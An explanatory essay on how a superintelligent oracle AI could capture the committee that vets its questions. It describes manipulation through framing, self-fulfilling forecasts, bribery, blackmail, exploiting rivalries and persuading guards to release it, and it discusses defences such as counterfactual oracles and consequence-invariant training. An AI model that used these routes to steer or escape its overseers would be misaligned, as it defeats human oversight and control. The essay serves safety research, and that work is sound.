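# How a superintelligent oracle could influence the committee that vets its questions

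## The oracle, the committee and the loop between them

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. It has no machinery, bank account or internet connection, and people decide what to do with its answers. Researchers studying superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at achieving its goals, took up the idea because a system that only answers questions looks easier to control than one that acts. In *Thinking inside the box*, the main early analysis of the idea, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

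*Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares the oracle with two bolder designs: a genie, which carries out one command and then waits for another, and a sovereign, which pursues long-range objectives on its own. The oracle has a political advantage over the sovereign. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 paper, points out that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, but all could agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately. Their agreement probably ends there, because they would want to ask very different questions, and someone has to choose among them.

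One way to choose an oracle's questions is to have a committee of reviewers approve or refuse each one before it is asked. But the oracle's answers change the world the reviewers live in, and the reviewers will often read those answers. An answer can alter who sits on the committee, what its members care about and how far they trust the oracle, and the altered committee then vets the next questions. No published work seems to study this exact arrangement. Work on oracles mostly describes a single user or guard, so most conclusions about a committee are inferred from a different setting.

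### Why restrict the questions at all

Confinement closes every channel except the answers, and Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, observe that even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through them. Their list of possible means includes feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery and answers that subtly steer events towards the oracle's release. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) adds answers that users cannot easily verify, which might advance a plan nobody has noticed. An oracle has little room for such influence when it answers a yes-or-no question about a theorem and supplies a proof that a separate program can check, but far more when it is asked for a ten-year economic strategy.

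Other questions are bad to ask even if the oracle isn't trying to manipulate anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that if people will read the answer, the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely. For example, if investors ask which share will rise most next week, they may bid up whichever one the oracle names, so that its answer determines the outcome it was supposed to describe.

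An honest answer can also help the wrong reader. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that advises a defender and an attacker without knowing which of them is listening. In one example, two players each search one of two places for a treasure, and they split it if they choose the same place. With no advice, each expects half. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, her expected share rises to three quarters. If it tells both players, each expects half again. The paper's main theorem covers almost all two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It shows that if public advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, an attacker can always work out his, provided he computes at least as well as she does and can solve systems of linear equations.

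The model is a single-round game with strictly opposed players, so it applies only loosely to real questions. In the model, the AI can avoid helping the attacker by saying nothing or by advising only the defender. This suggests a role for a committee, since reviewers who know who is asking and who will see the answer can choose between those options case by case.

### Methods of control and the people who apply them

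Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed and criticised various ways of controlling an oracle, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* summarises the main ones. Most of them act on the oracle itself, by confining it, shaping its motives, limiting its output or resetting it between questions. Another would restrict people to asking questions that humans could solve themselves, given enough time. After the oracle had answered, they could pick a random sample of its answers, check those thoroughly and estimate how far to trust the rest. This restriction is a serious drawback, because the questions people most want to ask a superintelligence are probably the ones they could not solve alone.

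A committee could add its own voting rules. If reviewers vote on a whole batch of questions before hearing any answers, the answers cannot affect their votes within that batch. The answers can still affect votes on the next batch, so the rule slows the oracle's influence but does not remove it.

The committee could also require a large majority, say nine-tenths, to approve a question. This would make it hard to push a dangerous question through, but it would also let a small minority block any question. An oracle may gain more from a refusal than from an approval, for example when a question would expose errors in its earlier answers. Another option is to let the oracle itself decline questions that it expects to be disruptive. This could help if the oracle is trustworthy, since it may foresee a disruption that the reviewers miss. But it would also let an untrustworthy oracle block questions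 without having to influence even a minority of the committee, and the committee could not easily tell whether the oracle was trustworthy.

Any such rule depends on the people who apply it, and according to the companion paper, all of them are vulnerable. The paper describes social engineering, the manipulation of people rather than machines, as the oracle's most dangerous tool. It predicts that a superintelligent oracle would guess each person's vulnerabilities and tailor its arguments to them. Altruism would not protect people, on this account, because the oracle could offer an end to poverty or disease as easily as a bribe.

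The best-known demonstration is informal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in five text conversations with human gatekeepers and persuaded three of them to release him. He kept the conversations secret and called such results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His published rules, which he wrote after the first two games, allow only one gatekeeper and exclude even a simulated committee. He left that variant for others to try.

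It is therefore unclear whether a committee would resist better than a single guard. The oracle would have to persuade several people, who could compare notes, but a committee also has internal politics. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* predicts that an oracle would exploit rivalries and institutional weaknesses more skilfully than any human could. The paper also raises the possibility that, without persuading anyone, the oracle becomes so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off.

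### One turn of the loop

Take a committee of nine reviewers. A question needs six votes to pass, so four refusals stop it, and forty questions come up each quarter. (The numbers are only illustrative. Under a nine-tenths rule this committee would have to be unanimous, since eight votes out of nine fall just short.) One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. Someone proposes a question: a ministry, a laboratory or one of the reviewers.
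2. The nine reviewers read the proposal and vote.
3. If at least six approve, the oracle answers.
4. People read the answer. They may include the reviewers, their colleagues and the officials who appoint them.
5. Some of those people act on it. They fund a project, drop a precaution or promote whoever asked the question.
6. The reviewers vote on the next question, in changed circumstances and perhaps with changed views.

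The committee judges the wording of a question at step 2. The oracle's influence enters at step 3 and reaches the committee at step 6, when the reviewers are already looking at a different question. Unless someone adds a further check, nobody votes on the answer or on how a run of answers has affected the voters. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an oracle which cares about its rewards over many questions might give answers that are each safe alone but dangerous in combination. They were concerned about escape from confinement, but the warning applies at least as well to influence over the committee. At forty questions a quarter, or 160 a year, a reviewer's judgment could shift a little after each answer without any single answer looking suspicious.

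Barring the reviewers from reading answers would not break the loop, because it also runs through step 5. For example, an answer might help a research programme succeed, and its director might gain standing and be appointed to the committee when a seat falls vacant. The answer would then have changed the committee's membership even though the existing reviewers never read it.

Timing also affects how often the oracle's answers can influence the committee's votes. If the committee votes on questions one at a time and reads each answer before the next vote, this loop can run forty times in a quarter, compared with once if it fixes all forty questions at the start.

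### What counts as capture

The committee should learn from the oracle's answers, and the loop is how it does so, so the loop is not harmful in itself. The harmful case is capture by the oracle, which is a lasting change in the committee's membership, priorities or trust that serves the oracle's ends or score and that accurate, evenly presented information would not have produced.

The definition mentions both "ends" and "score" because researchers disagree about whether an oracle must have ends. *Superintelligence 15* reproduces an old argument by Yudkowsky that it must, because a system can't find good answers without directing its thinking towards something. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) hope to avoid this. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they propose training a predictor that never acquires a stake in what its predictions bring about, and contrast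 this approach with earlier attempts to contain a finished superintelligence. Capture is possible whoever is right, because a system without anything one would call an aim may still have been trained with rewards for answers that reviewers liked, and its answers may then influence the reviewers much as if it had one.

Membership is the most visible of the three things that can change. An answer might make a reviewer's past judgments look foolish, so that she resigns, or recommend expertise that a particular candidate happens to have. Changes in priorities are harder to see. If the oracle gives rich, exciting answers about drug design and dull ones about its own reliability, the committee may gradually come to use most of its forty questions on drug design, even though each vote will look sensible.

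The more the reviewers trust the oracle, the less checking they demand before they rely on an answer. Some evidence from a different setting suggests that people readily treat AI systems as authorities. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants discussed a personal decision with a conversation partner for six to eight turns. They sent more messages that treated the partner as an oracle when it was an AI than when they believed it was human, and those who had described AI in warmer terms beforehand sent more of these messages. The participants were weighing their own choices and had no duty to be sceptical, so trained reviewers may behave differently. Deference of this kind is also different from measured persuasion.

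A human faction can also capture the committee, which is easy to confuse with capture by the oracle. Six reviewers who owe their seats to the same sponsor could approve whatever the sponsor wants to ask, even if the oracle answers every question honestly. *Superintelligence 15* notes that an oracle might be misused even if it works as intended. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate human misuse from their safety argument, so the problem would remain even if their approach succeeded completely on its own terms. Rules on appointments and conflicts of interest address a faction but do little about slanted answers. The two kinds of capture can also reinforce each other, since an oracle whose answers consistently favour one faction may gain a bloc of loyal reviewers who sincerely believe that they are the ones using it.

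The remaining question is how to tell capture from an honest change of mind. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that influence is not itself a fault, because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answers. He worries about the oracle's discretion, meaning its freedom to choose among several valid answers. A committee can turn this idea into a practical test by asking whether an equally accurate answer, framed differently, would have produced the same change. Framing here means the choice of wording, order, emphasis and omissions in an answer, whose individual statements may all be true.

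Suppose the nine reviewers ask whether a shorter vetting procedure would be good enough. The oracle could reply that the shorter procedure would have given the same verdict on thirty-eight of last quarter's forty questions, or that it would have let through two questions the committee refused. Both replies are true and describe the same record. If the reviewers would adopt the shorter procedure after reading either reply, the facts persuaded them, but if they would adopt it only after reading the first, the framing did. Because lighter vetting also gives the oracle more room, a lasting switch due to framing would look like capture.

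The test is hard to apply because no reviewer can read both versions for the first time, so someone else has to supply the comparison. Whoever writes the alternative version must also know what the oracle left out, which is difficult when the oracle knows more than anyone involved. More than one answer may also be accurate. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes how an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may well choose a self-fulfilling phrasing if it has enough freedom over its wording. If such an oracle is asked whether a certain reviewer will keep her seat, either "probably" or "probably not" might turn out correct once her colleagues have read it.

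## Giving the oracle no reason to influence the committee

An oracle has a reason to prefer self-fulfilling answers if people reward it for answers that come true. If its designers scored or trained it differently, that reason might disappear, and the committee would need protection only from accidental influence. Researchers have proposed several such designs, but each still needs to be tested with a committee whose members change as they read what the oracle writes.

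### Four sources of influence

The most obvious source of a reason to influence the committee is a score that depends on something readers can change, as in the earlier examples of the share tip and the reviewer's seat. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a respected system's forecast of a bankruptcy helps to cause it.

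Training on approval gives the oracle a more direct reason to influence the committee. Developers often ask people to compare a model's answers, then reinforce the kind that people prefer. Bengio and colleagues argue that this explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on the evaluators, which favours steering people over answering them. If the committee members are the evaluators, the oracle is trained to please them. Methods meant to expose errors can also reward influence over people. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compares proposals including debate, in which two systems argue for rival answers and the one that convinces the user is rewarded. The next section describes experiments in which approval training taught models to target receptive people.

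An oracle might also have a goal that nobody gave it on purpose. Armstrong and O'Rourke model a worst case in which the oracle wants to escape, escape brings the highest possible reward, and at least one available answer would eventually lead to it. Such an oracle gives the escape answer whatever the question. The same reasoning applies if the oracle wants a friendlier committee, although a friendlier committee is harder to recognise than an escape.

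An oracle can influence the committee even without a goal. Suppose developers produce several versions of an oracle that differ by chance, and the committee keeps the version whose answers it likes best. The version it keeps is probably more pleasing than average, even though none of them was trying to please anyone, and its successors may inherit whatever made it so.

### The committee in a causal diagram

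A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. It has nodes for the decisions, for the scores that the decision-maker tries to raise and for everything else that matters, and its arrows run from causes to effects. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues drew one for a question-answering system, in which the answer changes the world and the state of the world determines the reward. Adding the committee gives the following picture, where "committee" means its membership, priorities and trust after the answer:

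```
               +-----------> outcome -----------+
               |                ^               |
               |                |               v
question --> ANSWER ------> COMMITTEE ---> score for this answer
                                |
                                v
                          next question ---> score for later answers
```

Three paths lead from the answer through the committee to a score. The outcome path matters when the question is about something the committee can affect. The approval path, the direct arrow from the committee to the score, exists if reviewers grade the answers. The next-question path exists if the oracle's total reward covers more than one answer.

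These paths determine whether the oracle can have an incentive to control the committee. Everitt and colleagues first defined an "intervention incentive", which a system has on a node if also being able to set that node would raise its best achievable score. This definition includes nodes the system cannot influence, just as a person might wish for weaker gravity. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a later, narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive. The oracle has this incentive over the committee if its expected score would differ were the committee to react as though the oracle had given some other answer, while the actual answer kept all its other effects. Such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram has a directed path from the answer through the committee to a score.

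The test is more useful for ruling out the incentive than for confirming it. If the diagram has no such path, the incentive cannot exist in the system it describes. If there is a path, whether the incentive exists depends on how strongly the reviewers react. For example, the oracle would have nothing to gain along the outcome path if the committee ignored every forecast about itself.

The diagram must also describe the oracle's training, because a finished oracle may receive no reward at all. In their comparison of safety proposals, Everitt and colleagues call a trained system's reward a kind of fiction once its parameters are frozen, but note that the system still acts as if it were pursuing that reward. An oracle trained on reviewers' grades may therefore keep trying to win the reviewers' approval after the grading stops. This persistence can also help the committee. If a system learned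 only from examples whose correct labels its answers could not affect, it should keep acting as though its answers had no effect on the outcome, even when they do.

Easy questions earn better scores, but this gives an oracle a reason to influence which questions it faces only if the next-question path exists. Suppose an oracle loses the square of its error on each forecast. It expects to lose nothing on an event that is certain and a quarter of a point on a fair coin toss. It therefore has a reason to steer the committee towards predictable subjects if its rewards add up over the year, but not if it cares only about its current answer.

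### One question with two true answers

Suppose the committee is considering whether to relax one of its vetting rules, and someone asks the oracle how likely that is. The chance is 0.4 if the oracle gives no forecast, but the reviewers react to forecasts. If the forecast is low, the rule looks settled and the campaign against it fades. If the forecast is high, relaxation looks inevitable and the rule's defenders turn to other matters.

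Suppose any forecast up to 0.3 makes the event's chance 0.1, any forecast of 0.7 or more makes it 0.9, and the chance rises linearly in between. If the oracle announces p and the chance becomes q, its expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event and the second from the error in the forecast.

| Announced chance | Chance after the announcement | Expected squared error |
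|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

An answer is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have heard it, so that p = q. This question has three such answers: 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The middle one is unstable, because a forecast slightly above or below 0.5 makes the actual chance even further from 0.5. An oracle scored on accuracy would not announce 0.4, the chance if it stayed silent, because 0.4 would score worse than 0.1 or 0.9. It would be indifferent between those two.

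So the accuracy score gives the oracle a reason to influence the committee but doesn't favor either decision. Anything else could then determine which decision the oracle pushes for, such as a hidden goal, an accident of training or the prospect of easier questions under a looser rule. An auditor would later find nothing wrong with the forecast, since either answer would have been accurate.

Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning a prediction that changes the chance of the event it predicts. Heitzig traces the subject to economists and sociologists of the 1920s to 1950s, who argued over whether anyone could publish a correct forecast of a social event. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that a correct public forecast exists under suitable conditions. They did not show that there is only one, and if people react abruptly to forecasts, there may be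 none. For example, if the reviewers relaxed the rule whenever the oracle said they were unlikely to, and kept it whenever the oracle said they were likely to relax it, every forecast would turn out wrong.

### Short answers and short memories

The crudest remedy is to let the oracle say very little. Suppose it may reply only "true", "false" or "unknown". Bengio and colleagues define a classifier of this kind, which returns "unknown" unless its probability is close to 1 or 0. Each such answer carries at most log₂ 3 bits (about 1.58), where a bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice. Forty answers carry at most about 63 bits, roughly as much as eight typed characters. If the oracle may also decline to answer, it has four options each time and the limit rises to 80 bits.

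A 63-bit answer is too short for a persuasive essay and leaves very little room for framing, but it can still be consequential. If the committee asks whether it will relax the rule, one bit is enough to choose between the two futures in the example. When answers are short, preventing influence therefore depends more on how the questions are worded. A one-word reply to "Is this proof correct?" has far less power over the committee than a one-word reply to "Should the chair resign?", and the reviewers can see the difference before they vote.

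Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle gives a short answer, chosen from a list that people have drawn up and checked in advance for anything dangerous. Its reward depends only on how that answer turns out. For example, if the list contains n companies and the question is whose shares will do best, the reward can be (n − r)/(n − 1), where r is the chosen company's final rank, so the best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

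The oracle must also care only about its next reward, because answers that are safe alone can be dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that two oracles could create the same danger. In their example, people who trust any message of up to five bits want a ten-bit answer, so they could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half until both have arrived, each oracle can supply part of a dangerous message and share the benefit. The safe procedure is to check and reward each answer before asking for the next.

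That procedure would be slow for a committee, since a forecast about next year's budget would hold up the other thirty-nine questions in the queue until the year was over. The list of permitted answers would also work poorly against capture of the committee. People can at least try to exclude the messages that would cause an escape, because escape is a definite event. But the oracle might capture the committee through ordinary answers, and a list that excluded both "the committee will keep the rule" and "the committee will relax it" would leave the oracle no answer to give.

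Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a test for unsuitable questions. A question is "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. The question about the rule fails, because the oracle can make the less likely outcome the more likely one by naming it. Reviewers could apply this test when they vote, but they would have to predict their own reactions.

They also suggest a way to ask which of several research projects is most promising when nobody can tell afterwards how good the rejected ones would have been. People fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The comparison can be entirely subjective. This looks fairly harmless with a single user, but if the reviewers make the comparison, the oracle gains by making them think well of its recommendation, which opens the approval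 path. Using judges who do not know which project the oracle recommended would largely close that path.

Resetting the oracle between questions removes its memory of earlier answers. Bengio and colleagues similarly require their own system to be stateless, meaning that its output depends only on the current query. A reset stops the oracle from storing a plan, but the committee still remembers the earlier answers. If one answer makes the reviewers more trusting, they will still be more trusting when the next copy of the oracle is questioned, and that copy may even be able to tell from the question's wording. Copies with the same long-term goal could each do part of the work of influencing the committee without exchanging messages. Resetting is most dependable for an oracle that cares only about its current score, but such an oracle is also the least likely to have a long-term plan.

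### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, puts no limit on the length of an answer. It changes which answers count:

1. The oracle gives an answer, o, to a question about some measurable quantity, F.
2. Occasionally, at random, an erasure occurs. Nobody reads the answer. An automatic system waits until F is known and pays the oracle a score, S(F, o).
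3. On all other occasions the operators give the oracle zero reward, switch it off and only then read the answer.

The reward is therefore R = I × S(F, o), where I equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The score S must be "proper", meaning that the oracle does best on average by reporting the expected value of F, as it does with negative squared error. Since only erased answers are scored, the oracle does best by reporting what it expects F to be if nobody reads its answer. An erased answer cannot change F, so the oracle gains nothing from self-fulfilling answers.

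Everitt, Ortega and colleagues use a causal diagram to explain why the oracle never has both a reason to influence the world and a means of doing so. When people read its answer, no arrow leads from the world to its reward. It can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, and the diagram then has no arrow from the answer to the world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the forecast, and 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast if people did. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the forecasts people read. For example, if a company would earn 6 without a forecast and the oracle predicts 6, the company earns 7.8 when people read the prediction. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have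 come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

This gap is the basis of Heitzig's objection. Whoever reads a counterfactual answer knows that nobody erased it, so it doesn't describe the world the reader lives in. In the committee's case, the oracle would report 0.4, and the reviewers' reaction would lower the chance to 0.3. How much this matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want their reactions to make the predictions false. A committee that asks what will go wrong if nobody intervenes is already asking a counterfactual question, but one that asks how people will react to its own announcement gets the wrong answer.

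The design also requires some discipline from the committee, which may badly want answers to the questions it approved. If one answer in twenty is erased, the reviewers lose two of their forty each quarter, and they must not simply approve the same questions again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting an erased question to a second oracle, because the first one may anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Asking again next quarter could have the same effect if the outcome is not yet known.

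*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version that displays every answer. The oracle computes the best answer for an imagined world in which its screen stays blank, then displays that answer in the real one. This makes training harder, because the records contain no examples of how people behave when the screen is blank. The paper suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. That may be good enough for predicting share prices, but it is less convincing for predicting the committee, because an answer on any subject may have changed how much the reviewers trust the oracle.

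Automatic scoring also narrows the range of questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. After an erasure, someone must test the treatment to provide a result against which to score the oracle's answer. A question such as "which vetting rule would be wisest?" can't be scored automatically, and reviewers would have to read the erased answers to score them themselves.

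The most serious gap is that an answer can influence which questions the committee asks next. Suppose the oracle cares about its total reward over the year. An answer that people read earns no reward, but it can lead the committee to choose more predictable questions later, and some of the answers to those will be erased and scored. The formula R = I × S(F, o) protects the committee only if the oracle does not care about later episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke state this condition when they say that the tasks must remain episodic, but their design cannot enforce it on an oracle that has learned in training to care about later episodes.

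### Removing the committee from the calculation

The counterfactual oracle gets no credit for any effect of its answers being read, including effects people want. For example, a ministry that asks which of three drug trials to fund would like to reward a recommendation that leads to a working drug. Farquhar and colleagues propose a more selective method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good score for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs, and a vetting committee seems to qualify too. Nobody can specify exactly how much the reviewers ought to trust the oracle, and an oracle with a reason to shift that trust might do great damage.

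Their remedy is a path-specific objective, which scores an action only on the effects it has through approved paths. The designers would choose a default answer, such as a blank page, estimate how the committee would develop after it, and score every candidate answer as if the committee had developed that way. The score for answer a changes from U(a, C(a)) to U(a, C(blank)), where C(x) is the state of the committee after answer x. The new score still counts the drug trial but excludes any advantage the answer gains by changing the committee.

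The calculation also ignores indirect effects on the delicate part of the world. If a successful answer earns a research director a seat on the committee, as in the earlier example, her arrival adds nothing to the score.

The method removes a reason for the oracle to influence the committee, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle trained this way may still affect the delicate state systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else. They therefore also require stability, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens with the right touch but withstands careless handling. Proving that a system is stable remains an open problem.

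A vetting committee may change even if the oracle doesn't try to influence it. An oracle that answers 160 questions a year correctly will earn the reviewers' trust, and they may then check its answers less. Whether this counts as capture depends on whether accurate, evenly presented information would have changed the reviewers in the same way. In either case, no one could detect the change from the score.

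Estimating the default is also difficult. Experiments alone cannot identify the quantities the method needs, except for effects one step ahead, so the designers need a causal model of how the committee would have developed without the answer. The best available model might well come from the oracle, which would then help determine its own score.

### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig accepts that answers influence people and tries to remove the oracle's choice among self-consistent answers. In his proposal, a fixed rule completely determines the set of probabilities the oracle reports.

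A reader who hears a set of chances may act on only part of it or ignore it. Heitzig therefore requires the set to contain exactly the chances that could result from all the ways a reader might respond. It would not be enough to require that the set contain the chance resulting from its own announcement. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet that condition, so somebody would still have to choose between them. Several sets may satisfy Heitzig's stricter rule too, but a theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others, and the oracle reports that one.

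If the oracle may report only intervals, the calculation can be simple. In the example about the rule, the oracle starts from 0.4, the chance without a forecast. Announcing 0.4 would bring the chance to 0.3, announcing 0.3 would bring it to 0.1, and announcing 0.1 would leave it there. The oracle therefore reports "between 0.1 and 0.4". This works if a higher forecast never lowers the chance, if small changes in the forecast never cause jumps in the chance, and if announcing a range always leads to a chance within the span of those that announcing its individual values would produce.

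The oracle is no longer free to prefer 0.9, but the rule has a weakness when the committee is divided. If the chance without a forecast had been 0.49, the same steps would have given an interval from 0.1 to 0.49. At 0.51, they would have given one from 0.51 to 0.9. A tiny change in this starting estimate therefore reverses the message, and on a close vote nobody could say which estimate was right. Heitzig notes that the rule can settle into whichever group of outcomes contains the starting point. He offers a variant that includes every self-consistent value, which here gives "between 0.1 and 0.9". This is nearly useless as a forecast, but it may be the fairest thing to tell the reviewers because it leaves the decision to them.

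Applying the rule also requires estimates of how the committee would react to announcements the oracle doesn't make. Records show only what followed the answer it actually gave, and Heitzig lists how to estimate the other reactions as an open question. An oracle that could bias those estimates would regain the freedom that the rule took away. Heitzig would have an internal network make the estimates and would train it only for accuracy, regardless of which set the rule finally selected. This approach depends largely on whether anyone can build a predictor that isn't influenced by how its predictions will be used.

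### Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose is meant to have no reason to influence the committee. They train it on a fixed dataset, labelled to separate direct observations from things people merely said. The only training target is the set of probabilities that follow from those data and a neutral starting assumption. Training is consequence-invariant, meaning that developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of the effects that releasing its answers has or would have. The Predictor may still learn to forecast those effects, including effects on reviewers.

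The formal definition uses swaps of possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve every starting probability. Training is consequence-invariant if it would proceed in the same way after any such swap, with the labels exchanged throughout. A process that favoured one future over an equally probable one would not meet this definition, because the swap would reverse which future it favoured.

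Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The forecast partly controls the direction, and any forecast between a quarter and three quarters comes true, so a Predictor with preferences would have considerable power over the number. Under their assumptions, up and down are mirror images. A consequence-invariant Predictor therefore cannot pull the number towards +5 from both sides, since it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still pull the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues also say the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, but they do not analyse this.

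A committee's options are rarely symmetric. Keeping a rule and relaxing it differ in their history, supporters and consequences, so there may be no way to swap their labels while preserving everything else. The formal condition might then do little to constrain the choice between a forecast of 0.1 and one of 0.9. Bengio and colleagues deal with such cases outside the Predictor. A surrounding program looks for an answer q that satisfies q = Q(event | the system announces q), where Q is the Predictor's estimate. If there are several, the program chooses by written criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted chance of harm. Whoever writes those criteria may therefore also decide whether the committee keeps its rule.

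The committee's preferences could undo this arrangement when developers replace the model. Suppose developers build five versions each quarter, have the reviewers try them all, and keep the one the reviewers like best. This process rewards an effect on the committee, even if every version's training was flawless. If the versions' appeal follows a bell curve, the winner will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations more appealing than the typical version. If the next five versions vary around that winner, the gains accumulate.

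Reviewers would not solve the problem by ignoring their feelings and keeping the version that proved most accurate in use. On the question about the rule, a version that announced 0.1 or 0.9 would have an expected squared error of 0.09, while one that announced the undisturbed chance of 0.4 would have an error of 0.22. A conscientious committee would therefore choose the version that made its own forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues rule out this method too, and their proposal allows the choice among versions to depend only on measurements from the fixed data. Events after release can be added to a later, larger dataset as ordinary evidence, but they can't be used to score a model.

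Even this leaves an indirect route, because the committee's choice of questions affects what people investigate, and so what the later collection contains. The current Predictor gains nothing by exploiting this, because its training data are already fixed. But if earlier answers have narrowed the committee's interests, the next Predictor will learn from a narrower record. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has slanted the data towards a particular effect, and they do not analyse deliberate slanting.

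Their main safety result bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound multiplies the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those with a similar training error, before training favours any of them, by the factor by which training could increase that share. The authors argue that the share is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and that there is no direct reason for training to increase it much. Slowly capturing the committee through many slanted answers resembles these harms, but a single forecast that prompts a key reviewer to resign might not.

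Bengio and colleagues add a filter that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by at least some threshold. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which successive changes in the odds add up.) Someone would first have to define capture precisely enough for the Predictor to estimate its probability. The filter also checks each release separately, so small effects could pass one at a time. If each of 160 answers in a year raised the log-odds of capture by 0.02 and the effects simply added up, a chance of 1 per cent would grow to about 20 per cent. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole run of answers, but they use it to define which Predictors count as dangerous in the theorem, not to filter answers.

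The authors acknowledge the limits of their argument, which concerns only hidden goals within the Predictor. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, questions written to trick the system, the safety of larger systems that act on the Predictor's output, or several Predictors that interact. It also does not show that the available data are sufficient to recognise the relevant dangers. The authors specify what the labelling of the data must achieve but do not supply a finished method for doing it. They also leave open exactly how the ban on rewarding consequences relates to the formal condition about relabelled futures.

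The most awkward of these admissions for a committee is that consequence-invariance is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour. Reviewers could not confirm it by questioning the oracle, however carefully they chose the questions. They would need to inspect the records of how developers trained the Predictor and selected it from the alternatives, including any part the committee played in the selection.

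## How far an answer can move a single reviewer

If the committee cannot confirm that the oracle has no reason to influence it, much depends on how well each reviewer resists what she reads. Researchers do not seem to have tested such reviewers, but they have measured how much AI systems can change the opinions, purchases and moral judgments of members of the public. Those systems were far weaker than a superintelligent oracle, but the people they influenced were also less prepared than a trained reviewer should be, so the results could understate or overstate the oracle's influence on a reviewer.

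### Two true answers to one question

Suppose someone proposes to ask the oracle which genetic changes would protect wheat against a fungal disease. The reviewers worry that the answer might also help someone to breed a fungus that overcomes the protection. Before they vote, they ask the oracle what came of its twelve earlier answers about crop diseases. It might reply:

> Plant breeders have already used four of the answers to produce resistant crops. There is no record of anyone misusing any of them. An employee once copied an answer outside the programme but later deleted the copy.

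Or it might reply:

An employee copied one of the answers outside the programme, and nobody noticed for three weeks. There is no record of misuse, but nobody has checked who read the copy. Eight of the twelve answers have not led to a resistant crop.

Every statement in both replies can be true. A reviewer who reads the first will probably see the wheat question as part of a useful line of research with one small lapse. If she reads the second, she will probably see careless handling and modest results. The opening fact affects how she reads the rest, and the first reply opens with the four successes while the second opens with the eight answers that didn't succeed. The first reply also leaves out the three-week delay and the fact that nobody checked who read the copy, while the second leaves out the deletion.

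Framing can change behaviour even if nobody intends it to. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32 per cent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, and attributes this to the positive framing the chatbot introduced. A summary may differ from a review in other ways, and a purchase usually needs less justification than a committee vote. Still, a reviewer who reads only the oracle's summary of a long technical record is exposed to the oracle's framing in much the same way as those shoppers were to the chatbot's.

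### AI against practised persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments (they recorded their plans before collecting the data), in which the AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which, and rated the position again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. They instructed the AI persuader to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier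 research.

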